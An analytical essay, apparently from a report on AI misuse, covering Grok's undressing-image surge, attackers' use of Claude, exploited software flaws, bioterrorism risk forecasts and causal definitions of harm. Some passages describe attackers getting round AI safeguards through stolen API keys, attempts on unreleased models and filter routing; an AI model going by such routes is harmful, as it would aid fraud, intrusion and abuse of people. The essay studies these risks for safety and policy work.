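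In the causal model, Musk's posts raised the number of attempts, the charge lowered it, and the content restrictions lowered the chance that an attempt succeeded. A sudden gain in capability is unlikely to explain the fourteenfold rise in use, because the feature was already months old.

But the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of any one step. Requests had begun to increase before Musk's posts, so part of the rise would probably have happened without them. X acted after an extraordinary surge, when some decline was likely anyway, and interest may have faded by itself in January. Press coverage and investigations by several governments could also have discouraged users. The comparison can't rule out an unannounced change to the generator either.

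AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, so most or all of those images came from before X announced the wider restrictions. X may have introduced the restrictions earlier than it said. The charge could also have lowered the share of revealing images by changing who made requests.

Comparing X with a similar service whose rules stayed the same would help to separate these explanations. Grok's own website and app are close to such a service, because X's restrictions did not cover them. On 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais. AI Forensics also found that the website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok's account on X, and was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors.

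Demand had therefore not disappeared, which makes it less likely that the fall on X was just the end of a fad. But without comparable figures from December, nobody can tell how much of this abuse had moved from X and how much was already there. Either way, figures from X alone would understate the remaining harm, although a private image may do less damage than a public one until someone shares it.

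Tools for undressing people in photos existed before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok produced 1.8 million images in nine days. Videos and images are not equivalent, but the difference is so large that most of those images probably would not have existed without Grok. The head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. A company can thus add a great deal of harm by making an existing capability easier to use.

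### How attackers used Claude

Text models leave less public evidence of misuse, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, propaganda and biological misuse. The report describes uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and Anthropic tries to judge this by speed, scale and depth.

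The cases give examples of speed, scale and depth. For speed, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Depth seems to mean how far attackers got into a target and what they could do there. For example, a Russian espionage group that used AI throughout its operations stole the software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out its design and suppliers.

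These are judgements rather than measurements like those from uplift experiments, because nobody observed the same attackers working without Claude. They are based on Anthropic's assessment that such campaigns required a team of skilled operators even a year earlier. The methods were familiar, such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on devices that lacked security updates. This fits the British National Cyber Security Centre's view that AI mainly saves attackers labour. But more automation did not always mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

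The propaganda cases show that a large amount of activity can lead to little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the content that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The operation in the Central African Republic reached more people because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Access to an audience is therefore an effect modifier. Anthropic can't see these operations once they go live, so it relies on other companies' data and public reporting to judge their reach.

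### Why Fable and Mythos were almost absent

The misuse cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, Anthropic's most capable kind. To explain why none of the cyberattacks involved these models, Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful tasks. This explanation is plausible given how the filters performed in tests, but there are others.

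Limited access probably contributed, since only vetted users could get Mythos and attackers wanted stronger models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed each time.

Fable was also available to the public for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers, because of its June release and suspension. This left little time for attackers with tools built around older models to switch to Fable, and for investigators to catch those who did.

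Anthropic may also have missed some cases. Several attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account, so their activity looked like the real customer's. Fable's filters passed cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker who started with Fable could have received help from Opus and been recorded as an Opus case.

The report also presents Anthropic's most notable and novel cases, not a representative sample. Even in a representative sample, Fable could be absent by chance. If a tenth of misuse involved Fable, 20 unrelated cases would include none that involved Fable about 12% of the time.

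The absence is thus only weak evidence that the safeguards are effective. Anthropic could provide better evidence by monitoring every model in the same way and publishing each model's rate of attempted misuse per active user, including blocked attempts.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Studying more cases reduces the influence of chance, but the way the cases are chosen can still bias the results. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Malware development was the most common use, with 560 accounts. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in a network).

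The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the attacker seemed, how much Claude helped with what they wanted to do, and how much damage they did or could have done. Multiplying the components would have given a score of zero to any case with one component at zero, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim could have looked harmless to investigators.

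The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The chance of success is one of the factors multiplied to get expected harm, so an attack with no chance of success adds nothing, however dangerous the attacker's intentions. Two accounts with the same score could therefore have very different expected harm.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection of riskier accounts could produce the same rise even if the attackers did not change. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier malicious accounts in each half-year, and the company documents a fifth of each group in the first half. It then has 200 low-risk and 100 riskier cases, so 33% are riskier. If in the second half it documents half of the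 riskier accounts and still a fifth of the low-risk ones, it has 250 riskier and 200 low-risk cases, and the share rises to 56%.

Better detection may explain only part of the rise in scores. Attackers' use of Claude to list the accounts on a system, which usually happens after a break-in, became 8.9% more common, while their use of it to develop attack tools became 12% less common. Anthropic also released stronger models during the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Because capability, attackers' habits and detection changed together, the rise in scores can't show how much each contributed.

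The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score. We would expect this if Claude let unskilled people do advanced work, but selection could also weaken the correlation. An unskilled attacker who gets little help from Claude may never be investigated in detail, and leaving out such people removes cases where skill and risk are both low.

### Does harm follow capability?

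Incident databases cover many companies, including those that publish nothing about misuse. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied cases from the AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020. She concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities".

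This seems to contradict the claim that capability raises harm potential, but Hoffmann considers every kind of AI harm, including accidents. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI system failing at its task. In another case, a scheduling program at Starbucks matched staff to expected customers as intended but left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. More capability would not necessarily make such harms worse, and could prevent some of the failures.

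Her conclusion also rests on the many cases involving single-purpose systems, rather than on a calculated correlation. A single-purpose system may have little general ability but be very good at one harmful task. For example, an app that undresses people in photos can do harm even though it can't write malware. The relevant capability for misuse is the ability to help with the particular harm.

Safeguards and differences in use could also hide a real effect of capability on harm. In the running example, the guarded capable model is associated with $15 million of harm a year, only $5 million more than the weak model. If the weak model were more popular and attracted 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000, it would be associated with $20 million, more than the capable model, even though capability still made each attempt more likely to succeed.

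The database relies on journalism, so it overrepresents striking incidents. It also misses harms that build up gradually without a distinct event. Outsiders often can't identify the model involved, and 48 of the 200 sampled incidents had too little information to tell whether someone had misused a general model or built a system to cause harm. Most of the evidence also predates the much stronger models of 2026.

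The weak correlation is therefore compatible with the causal model, but it is evidence against using capability alone to predict harm. Hoffmann considers the context and governance of an AI system better predictors, and the Grok case supports her. The causal model would have a more serious problem if harm did not increase with relevant capability among products with similar users and safeguards. No incident database yet has the data to test this.

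### More software flaws, and more exploited ones

Software flaws provide evidence on a much larger scale. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). CVE.ICU separately counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

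Counts of published flaws don't measure harm, because the flaws existed before anyone found them and publication gives defenders a chance to fix them. Counts of exploited flaws, which attackers have used in practice, are closer to a measure of harm. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that are exploited at a steady 1.4% or so. At a steady share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles, since 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400.

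The actual rise was smaller because the share had been higher in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. By 13 November 2026 it had added 1,363 that year, 54% more than in all of 2025. Other counts also show exploited flaws increasing, though by less than published flaws did.

| Count | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
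| Cisco Talos, October 2026 compared with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled to 10,740 | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

The first row comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the second from *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), and the third from *Google* (Greig, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025. The organisations use different lists of exploited flaws, so their totals are not comparable, but all three show an increase.

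After the first half of the year, VulnCheck's Garrity judged the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest". Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Exploitation seems to have sped up since then. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June and, if its November total uses the same definition, another 868 in the next four and a half months, more than twice as many per month.

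The 1.4% figure is the number of flaws added to the exploited list in a period divided by the number published in the same period. Some of the exploited flaws were published earlier, so the figure is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw. Attackers may take months to use a flaw, and defenders may take longer to notice, so the share of 2026's flaws that will eventually be exploited is still unknown. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers may have become faster, but part of the fall could reflect the growing number of recent flaws available to exploit.

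These counts also don't show how much of the increase is due to attackers using AI. Greig reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study security updates and learn how to exploit the flaws those updates fix. That would be misuse, but the same updates protect everyone who installs them in time. The lists count a flaw once whether attackers used it against one victim or thousands, so harm could have risen by much less or much more than the 54% rise in exploited flaws.

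## Expert forecasts and risk models of the whole chain

There is no known case of a deadly epidemic that someone started deliberately with a model's help, so researchers can't count cases and argue about the causes, as they can with the hundreds of software flaws that attackers exploit every year. We would also learn little from a long period without such an epidemic. If the risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of having none in 30 years would be 91%. At 1.5% a year, five times the risk, the chance would still be 64%.

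Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage a successful attempt does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that cybersecurity researchers can compare estimates of all three with records such as breach reports. For a sophisticated biological attack, nobody has usable data on any of the three.

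Researchers divide the path to harm into links and estimate each one from the available evidence, using expert judgement to fill the gaps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for analysing this whole chain, not just testing a model's biological capabilities. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons.

### A model of a lone attacker

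*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one narrow scenario, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The calculation starts with three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of those the authorities would fail to stop, and how many would try in a given year. The calculation ends with the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

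Righetti then supposes that a future AI system coaches people in laboratory work and planning. This system would have to pass two tests. A randomised trial would have to find that it enables another 10% of science graduates to synthesise influenza, and an expert panel would have to judge that the attack plans it helps to write are satisfactory. Anterola and colleagues describe an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference between plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

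| Righetti's estimates (90% intervals in brackets) | Without such AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates able to make a virus | 1% | 11% |
| Others able to make a virus | 0.1% | 1% |
| People who could engineer viruses | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

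These estimates assume no new safeguards, so they describe harm potential rather than residual risk. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are outside the group that Righetti considers most likely to attack. Righetti assumes that 0.3 in a million capable biology PhDs would attempt an attack each year. For science graduates, the figure is 0.03 in a million, rising to 0.06 with AI. No laboratory trial can measure these rates, but they affect the total risk just as much as laboratory skill does.

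Righetti is more confident that AI would raise the risk than about the level of risk with or without it. Much of the uncertainty, such as whether an attack would become an epidemic, applies equally in both cases, so the overlap between the two intervals for the yearly chance doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement with the analysis is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because people who have read someone else's number tend to stay close to it.

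### A survey of experts and forecasters

Researchers can ask people to estimate the overall risk directly instead of combining estimates for each link in the chain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate.

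Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
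| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with AI safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of capabilities. The AI safeguards in the last row are protection against jailbreaks and a requirement that developers keep the weights of the most advanced models private. DNA screening means that major economies legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

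Together, the measures avert most of the added risk:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 89%

The 1.5% estimate should not go into this calculation, because it belongs to a different scenario. The result is also only a rough guide to what any one expert believed, since each figure is the median answer to a separate question.

The 0.4% figure assumes both measures, so it can't be used to work out how much AI safeguards would achieve alone. DNA screening would also obstruct attackers who don't use AI, which lowers the baseline risk. Suppose screening reduced the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI would then account for 0.2 of the remaining 0.4 percentage points, and the measures would have removed 79% of AI's contribution instead of 89%.

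The 0.4% does not describe present conditions either. Developers still publish the weights of capable models. IFP, an American think tank, describes a public letter in which scientists and technology executives asked the US Congress to make DNA screening mandatory.

### What happened to the assumed capabilities

OpenAI's o3 had matched the best virology team by April 2025, according to tests that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Most participants had expected AI to do this only after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second assumed capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Anterola and colleagues report that by July 2026 the best models scored about 52% on the virology test, compared with about 22% for experts, and had little room left to improve on the written questions.

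On the public evidence, the assumption about non-experts and influenza is far from met. In the wet-laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 5% of novices with AI completed the three central tasks, which involved a virus less demanding than influenza.

The rise in the median expert's risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% is not the causal effect of AI passing the virology test. An expert who hears that AI has matched top virologists years early will also expect other skills to arrive early, including some that matter more to an attacker. General progress in AI is therefore a confounder. AI has now passed the test, but 1.5% is too high if those other skills have not arrived with it.

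A later survey by the institute supports this interpretation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a different panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the virology result was public. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the question covered a broader event that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The definition also covered laboratory accidents, so not all of this risk comes from misuse.

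Forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much.

### Checking forecasts against the laboratory trial

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2028, but Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
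|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel clearly expected too many people with AI to succeed. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants with AI would have completed the tasks, but only four did. The evidence against the panel's view of uplift is weaker. The panel's medians imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's very wide interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

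Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. Similarly, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that a group of practised forecasters seems to have beaten experts in modelling infectious disease on several questions about the pandemic. It also links overconfidence to the feedback people get. Weather forecasters, for instance, appear to judge their own uncertainty well, whereas people who predict bioterrorism hardly ever find out whether their estimates were good.

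The forecasts in the two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Forecasters expected AI to pass a written virology test years later than it did, and they expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. So we can't correct such forecasts by raising or lowering them all.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but this may not mean they became more accurate, since the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results.

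Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a more worrying trial result. If 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% without them, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would little more than double the risk, presumably because attackers face other obstacles and some outbreaks would not involve novices. The panel did not expect such a result soon; its median prediction for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

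### From a scenario to a range of damage

SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, has developed a general method for building these models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide it into six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The scenarios they have modelled include a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand payment.

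1. Choose a scenario by specifying the attacker, the target and the method of attack.
2. Divide the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, such as gaining access and then running malicious software.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review.
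4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help. For cyberattacks, SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.
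6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of yearly damage.

The simulation matters because uncertainty can raise expected harm. In the running example, 1,000 attempts with a 1.5% success rate cause $15 million of harm a year. Suppose an expert thinks that 500, 1,000 and 2,000 attempts are equally likely, and that success rates of 0.5%, 1.5% and 4.5% are also equally likely. The nine possible combinations range from $2.5 million to $90 million. Multiplying the best guesses gives only the middle value, $15 million, but the average is about $25 million because a few combinations are much worse than the rest.

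### What SaferAI's cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of the nine, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Expected damage from phishing rose most, because models can research victims and write personalised emails. It rose further when the paper assumed a model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

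No single factor drove the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, which is surprising if, as the British cyber agency believes, AI mainly saves attackers labour.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected damage. This was partly because the estimators thought unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It was also partly an artefact of the estimators often giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the extreme outcomes that had raised the average.

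The finding about seven scenarios is largely based on one language model's judgment. Human experts estimated AI's effect only in the scenario of ransomware against small companies, where nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached gave estimates. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

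SaferAI compared the two methods on the one scenario that both covered. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps, and the humans' estimate of the total increase was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The human estimates also had flaws. One person gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and seems to have ignored it.

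Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, so their models estimate harm potential. They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which would be one-sixth in the running example. They leave out any improvement in defences, and they advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

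### A common threshold for cyberattacks

AI companies each set their own thresholds for dangerous capability, so the thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and use SaferAI's approach to estimate how much harm, in dollars, a given cyber capability would cause.

Their calculation starts with the damage cybercrime does in a year without AI, which they put at $500 billion. This figure comes from an earlier study, which gave a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the total among ten kinds of attack and estimate how many more attacks of each kind a model like Claude Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it through a public service.

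For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and 10% more with it. They take the success rate of the extra attempts from AISI's simulated network, which Mythos Preview took over in 6 of 10 runs. Each success costs $4 million:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. This figure is then multiplied by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access without special filters.

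| Type of release | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, most skilled attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

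Vetting is least effective against the most skilled attackers because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. The multiplier applies only to the harm that AI adds, which avoids the flaw in dividing all harm by safeguards. But the calculation covers one model at a time, so it leaves out attackers who switch to another model.

To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to

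1 / 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of public access. The $1 billion comes from a Californian law, SB 53, which uses it to define a catastrophe caused by a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own figure is a yearly total, made up mostly of many small crimes. Crossing $1 billion in this sense is much easier than causing a catastrophe.

They also stress that they chose the inputs to illustrate the method. They adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to total $500 billion, and no measurements support the release multipliers. Exposure could be as high as 7.4% if the baseline were $100 billion, but only 0.74% if it were $1 trillion.

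The result depends little on the dangerous capability that AISI measured. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other attacks by less skilled criminals. By the same method, a model that never completed AISI's simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, so its exposure would have to fall to 2%. Some omissions could change the result more. The calculation doesn't count the benefit to existing attackers, but if AI raised the success rate of the original 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion. Better defences that stopped three-quarters of the added harm from less skilled criminals would bring the total down to $30.7 billion.

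Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that does not rely on these dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing AISI's simulated attack within a fixed computing budget was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower confidence limit was above zero. This rule is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the requirement, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the limit above zero.

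### Why they gave no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological attacks and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. No available test combines coverage of the whole chain, room for better models to score higher, and confirmation by outsiders. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the chain. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise.

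Even the structure of the chain is uncertain, because attackers may have more than one way through some stages. If two independent ways through a stage each have a 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of getting through. A model that includes only one would underestimate the risk. Automated laboratories could also make the hardest stages easier over time.

Righetti did give figures for a similar attack, but for a different purpose. A rough estimate with a wide interval can help someone decide whether a risk deserves attention, but a threshold that obliges companies to act needs a result that different assessors would agree on.

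### The problem of false precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement even when most of its inputs are guesses. People may repeat it without its range, and a company that wants to release a model could choose inputs that give an acceptable answer. Righetti reports that experts have long debated whether such calculations suit terrorism at all. The researchers Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions.

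Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse than numbers, because nobody can show that a prediction of a "significant" increase in risk was wrong. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the people who built it have to find out why. Separate estimates for each factor also let experts see where they disagree.

This reply is persuasive only where someone can check the estimate, and totals are often hard to check. An extra $67.9 billion would raise yearly cybercrime damage by about 14%, which would be impossible to detect when the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individual links are easier to check. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases phishing attempts by 20%, and email providers could compare that with their own records. In biology, forecasters can already compare their predictions with the laboratory trial, in which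 fewer novices succeeded than they had expected. There is no comparable test of how many capable people would attempt an attack, so that part of the estimate will probably remain a matter of judgement.

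## Dividing a harm among its causes

Even when every figure in a risk model is known exactly, someone must still decide how much of the harm to attribute to each cause. The usual starting point is the counterfactual test, under which a cause accounts for the harm that would not have happened without it. In the running example, harm is $40 million a year when a company offers the capable model without safeguards. The amount of that harm caused by the company's decision depends on what else the company might have done.

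| What the company could have done instead | Harm in that case | Harm its decision added |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the weak model, or none | $10 million | $30 million |
| Offer the capable model with safeguards | $15 million | $25 million |
| Offer none, while a rival offers an equally capable unguarded model to the same attackers | $40 million | $0 |

The same ambiguity arises when a company does add safeguards. Harm is then $15 million a year, which is $5 million more than if the company had offered no model and $25 million less than if it had offered the model without safeguards. Both figures correctly describe the company's effect on harm, but they use different baselines.

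Choosing a comparison means deciding what the company should have done, or what companies normally do. Two groups of researchers have used causal models to build that choice into a definition of harm.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have followed from a default action. In a drug trial, for instance, the default could be a placebo. They define the harm an action did as

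harm = Σ P(the default would have led to outcome o) × max(0, value of o − value of the actual outcome)

The sum covers every outcome o that the default could have led to, and the probabilities take account of what actually happened. Cases where the default would have been worse count as zero, so they can't cancel out cases where it would have been better.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a trial that compared survival rates would find no difference. But half of the people Treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without treatment, while Treatment 1 kills no one.

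Richens and colleagues prove that the average effect of an action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In their example, two treatments each raise survival by 30 percentage points, but Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none, while Treatment 2 saves 40% and harms 10%. Survival rates alone can't distinguish the two treatments. Similarly, uplift trials can't show whether the model also made some people fail who would otherwise have succeeded.

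The definition can give the wrong answer when a second threat would have caused the same loss. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob loses his clubs either way, so the formula gives zero harm, though Alice clearly harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along one causal path. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by leaving Eve nothing to steal. They isolate the direct path by imagining that Alice doesn't steal the clubs while Eve still behaves as she actually did. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

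Someone still has to choose the path, because the causal model doesn't determine which is right. Two cases can have the same causal structure and still lead people to different judgments about harm. If Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2, most people would say that Alice harmed him. If Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, some philosophers say that she did not harm him.

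A guarded AI model can be in Alice's position. Suppose it attracts 1,000 attackers who would otherwise have used an unguarded rival, which reduces harm from $40 million to $15 million a year. The guarded model adds $5 million of harm along the direct path, holding fixed that nobody uses the rival, but it prevents $25 million when both paths are counted.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) raises a further problem with the choice of default. A doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action and did no harm by definition. Similarly, if the default is to use industry-standard safeguards, a company that meets the standard has harmed nobody, however weak the standard is.

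### Harm as actual causation

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of well-being. In their definition, an action harms someone if it actually causes an outcome worse for that person than the default, when an alternative could have led to a better one.

The simple counterfactual test changes the action and lets everything else follow from the change. The test for actual causation also lets us keep some other facts as they really were. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and take away the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

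The default separates harming people from failing to help them. A waiter is worse off when a diner leaves no tip. Beckers and colleagues consider this harmful in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. They see the freedom to choose a default as an advantage because it shows where people disagree. It is also the main difficulty with the definition, since two people who agree on every fact can reach opposite verdicts by choosing different defaults.

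This is less of a problem for misuse than for tips, because few people would deny that people are entitled not to be defrauded or hacked. Disputes are more likely to be about which alternatives were available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more. If doing nothing was the only alternative, the manufacturer can argue that the injury was justified. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have steered around the stationary car. An AI company makes a similar argument to the manufacturer's if it claims it had to choose between releasing a model with imperfect safeguards and leaving the market to a worse rival. Its critics could answer that it might have waited a few months for better filters.

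In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also measure how much harm an action does. They subtract the value of what actually happened from the value of the default or of the alternative's outcome, whichever is worse. They calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with the 0% and 10% that Richens and colleagues found. The 20% equals the share of patients whom Treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. The 16% matches the share who die after Treatment 1 but whom Treatment 2 would have cured (80% of 20%).

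Richens and colleagues object that this approach sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful, and that it becomes impractical in models with many variables or with continuous variables, such as the dose of a drug.

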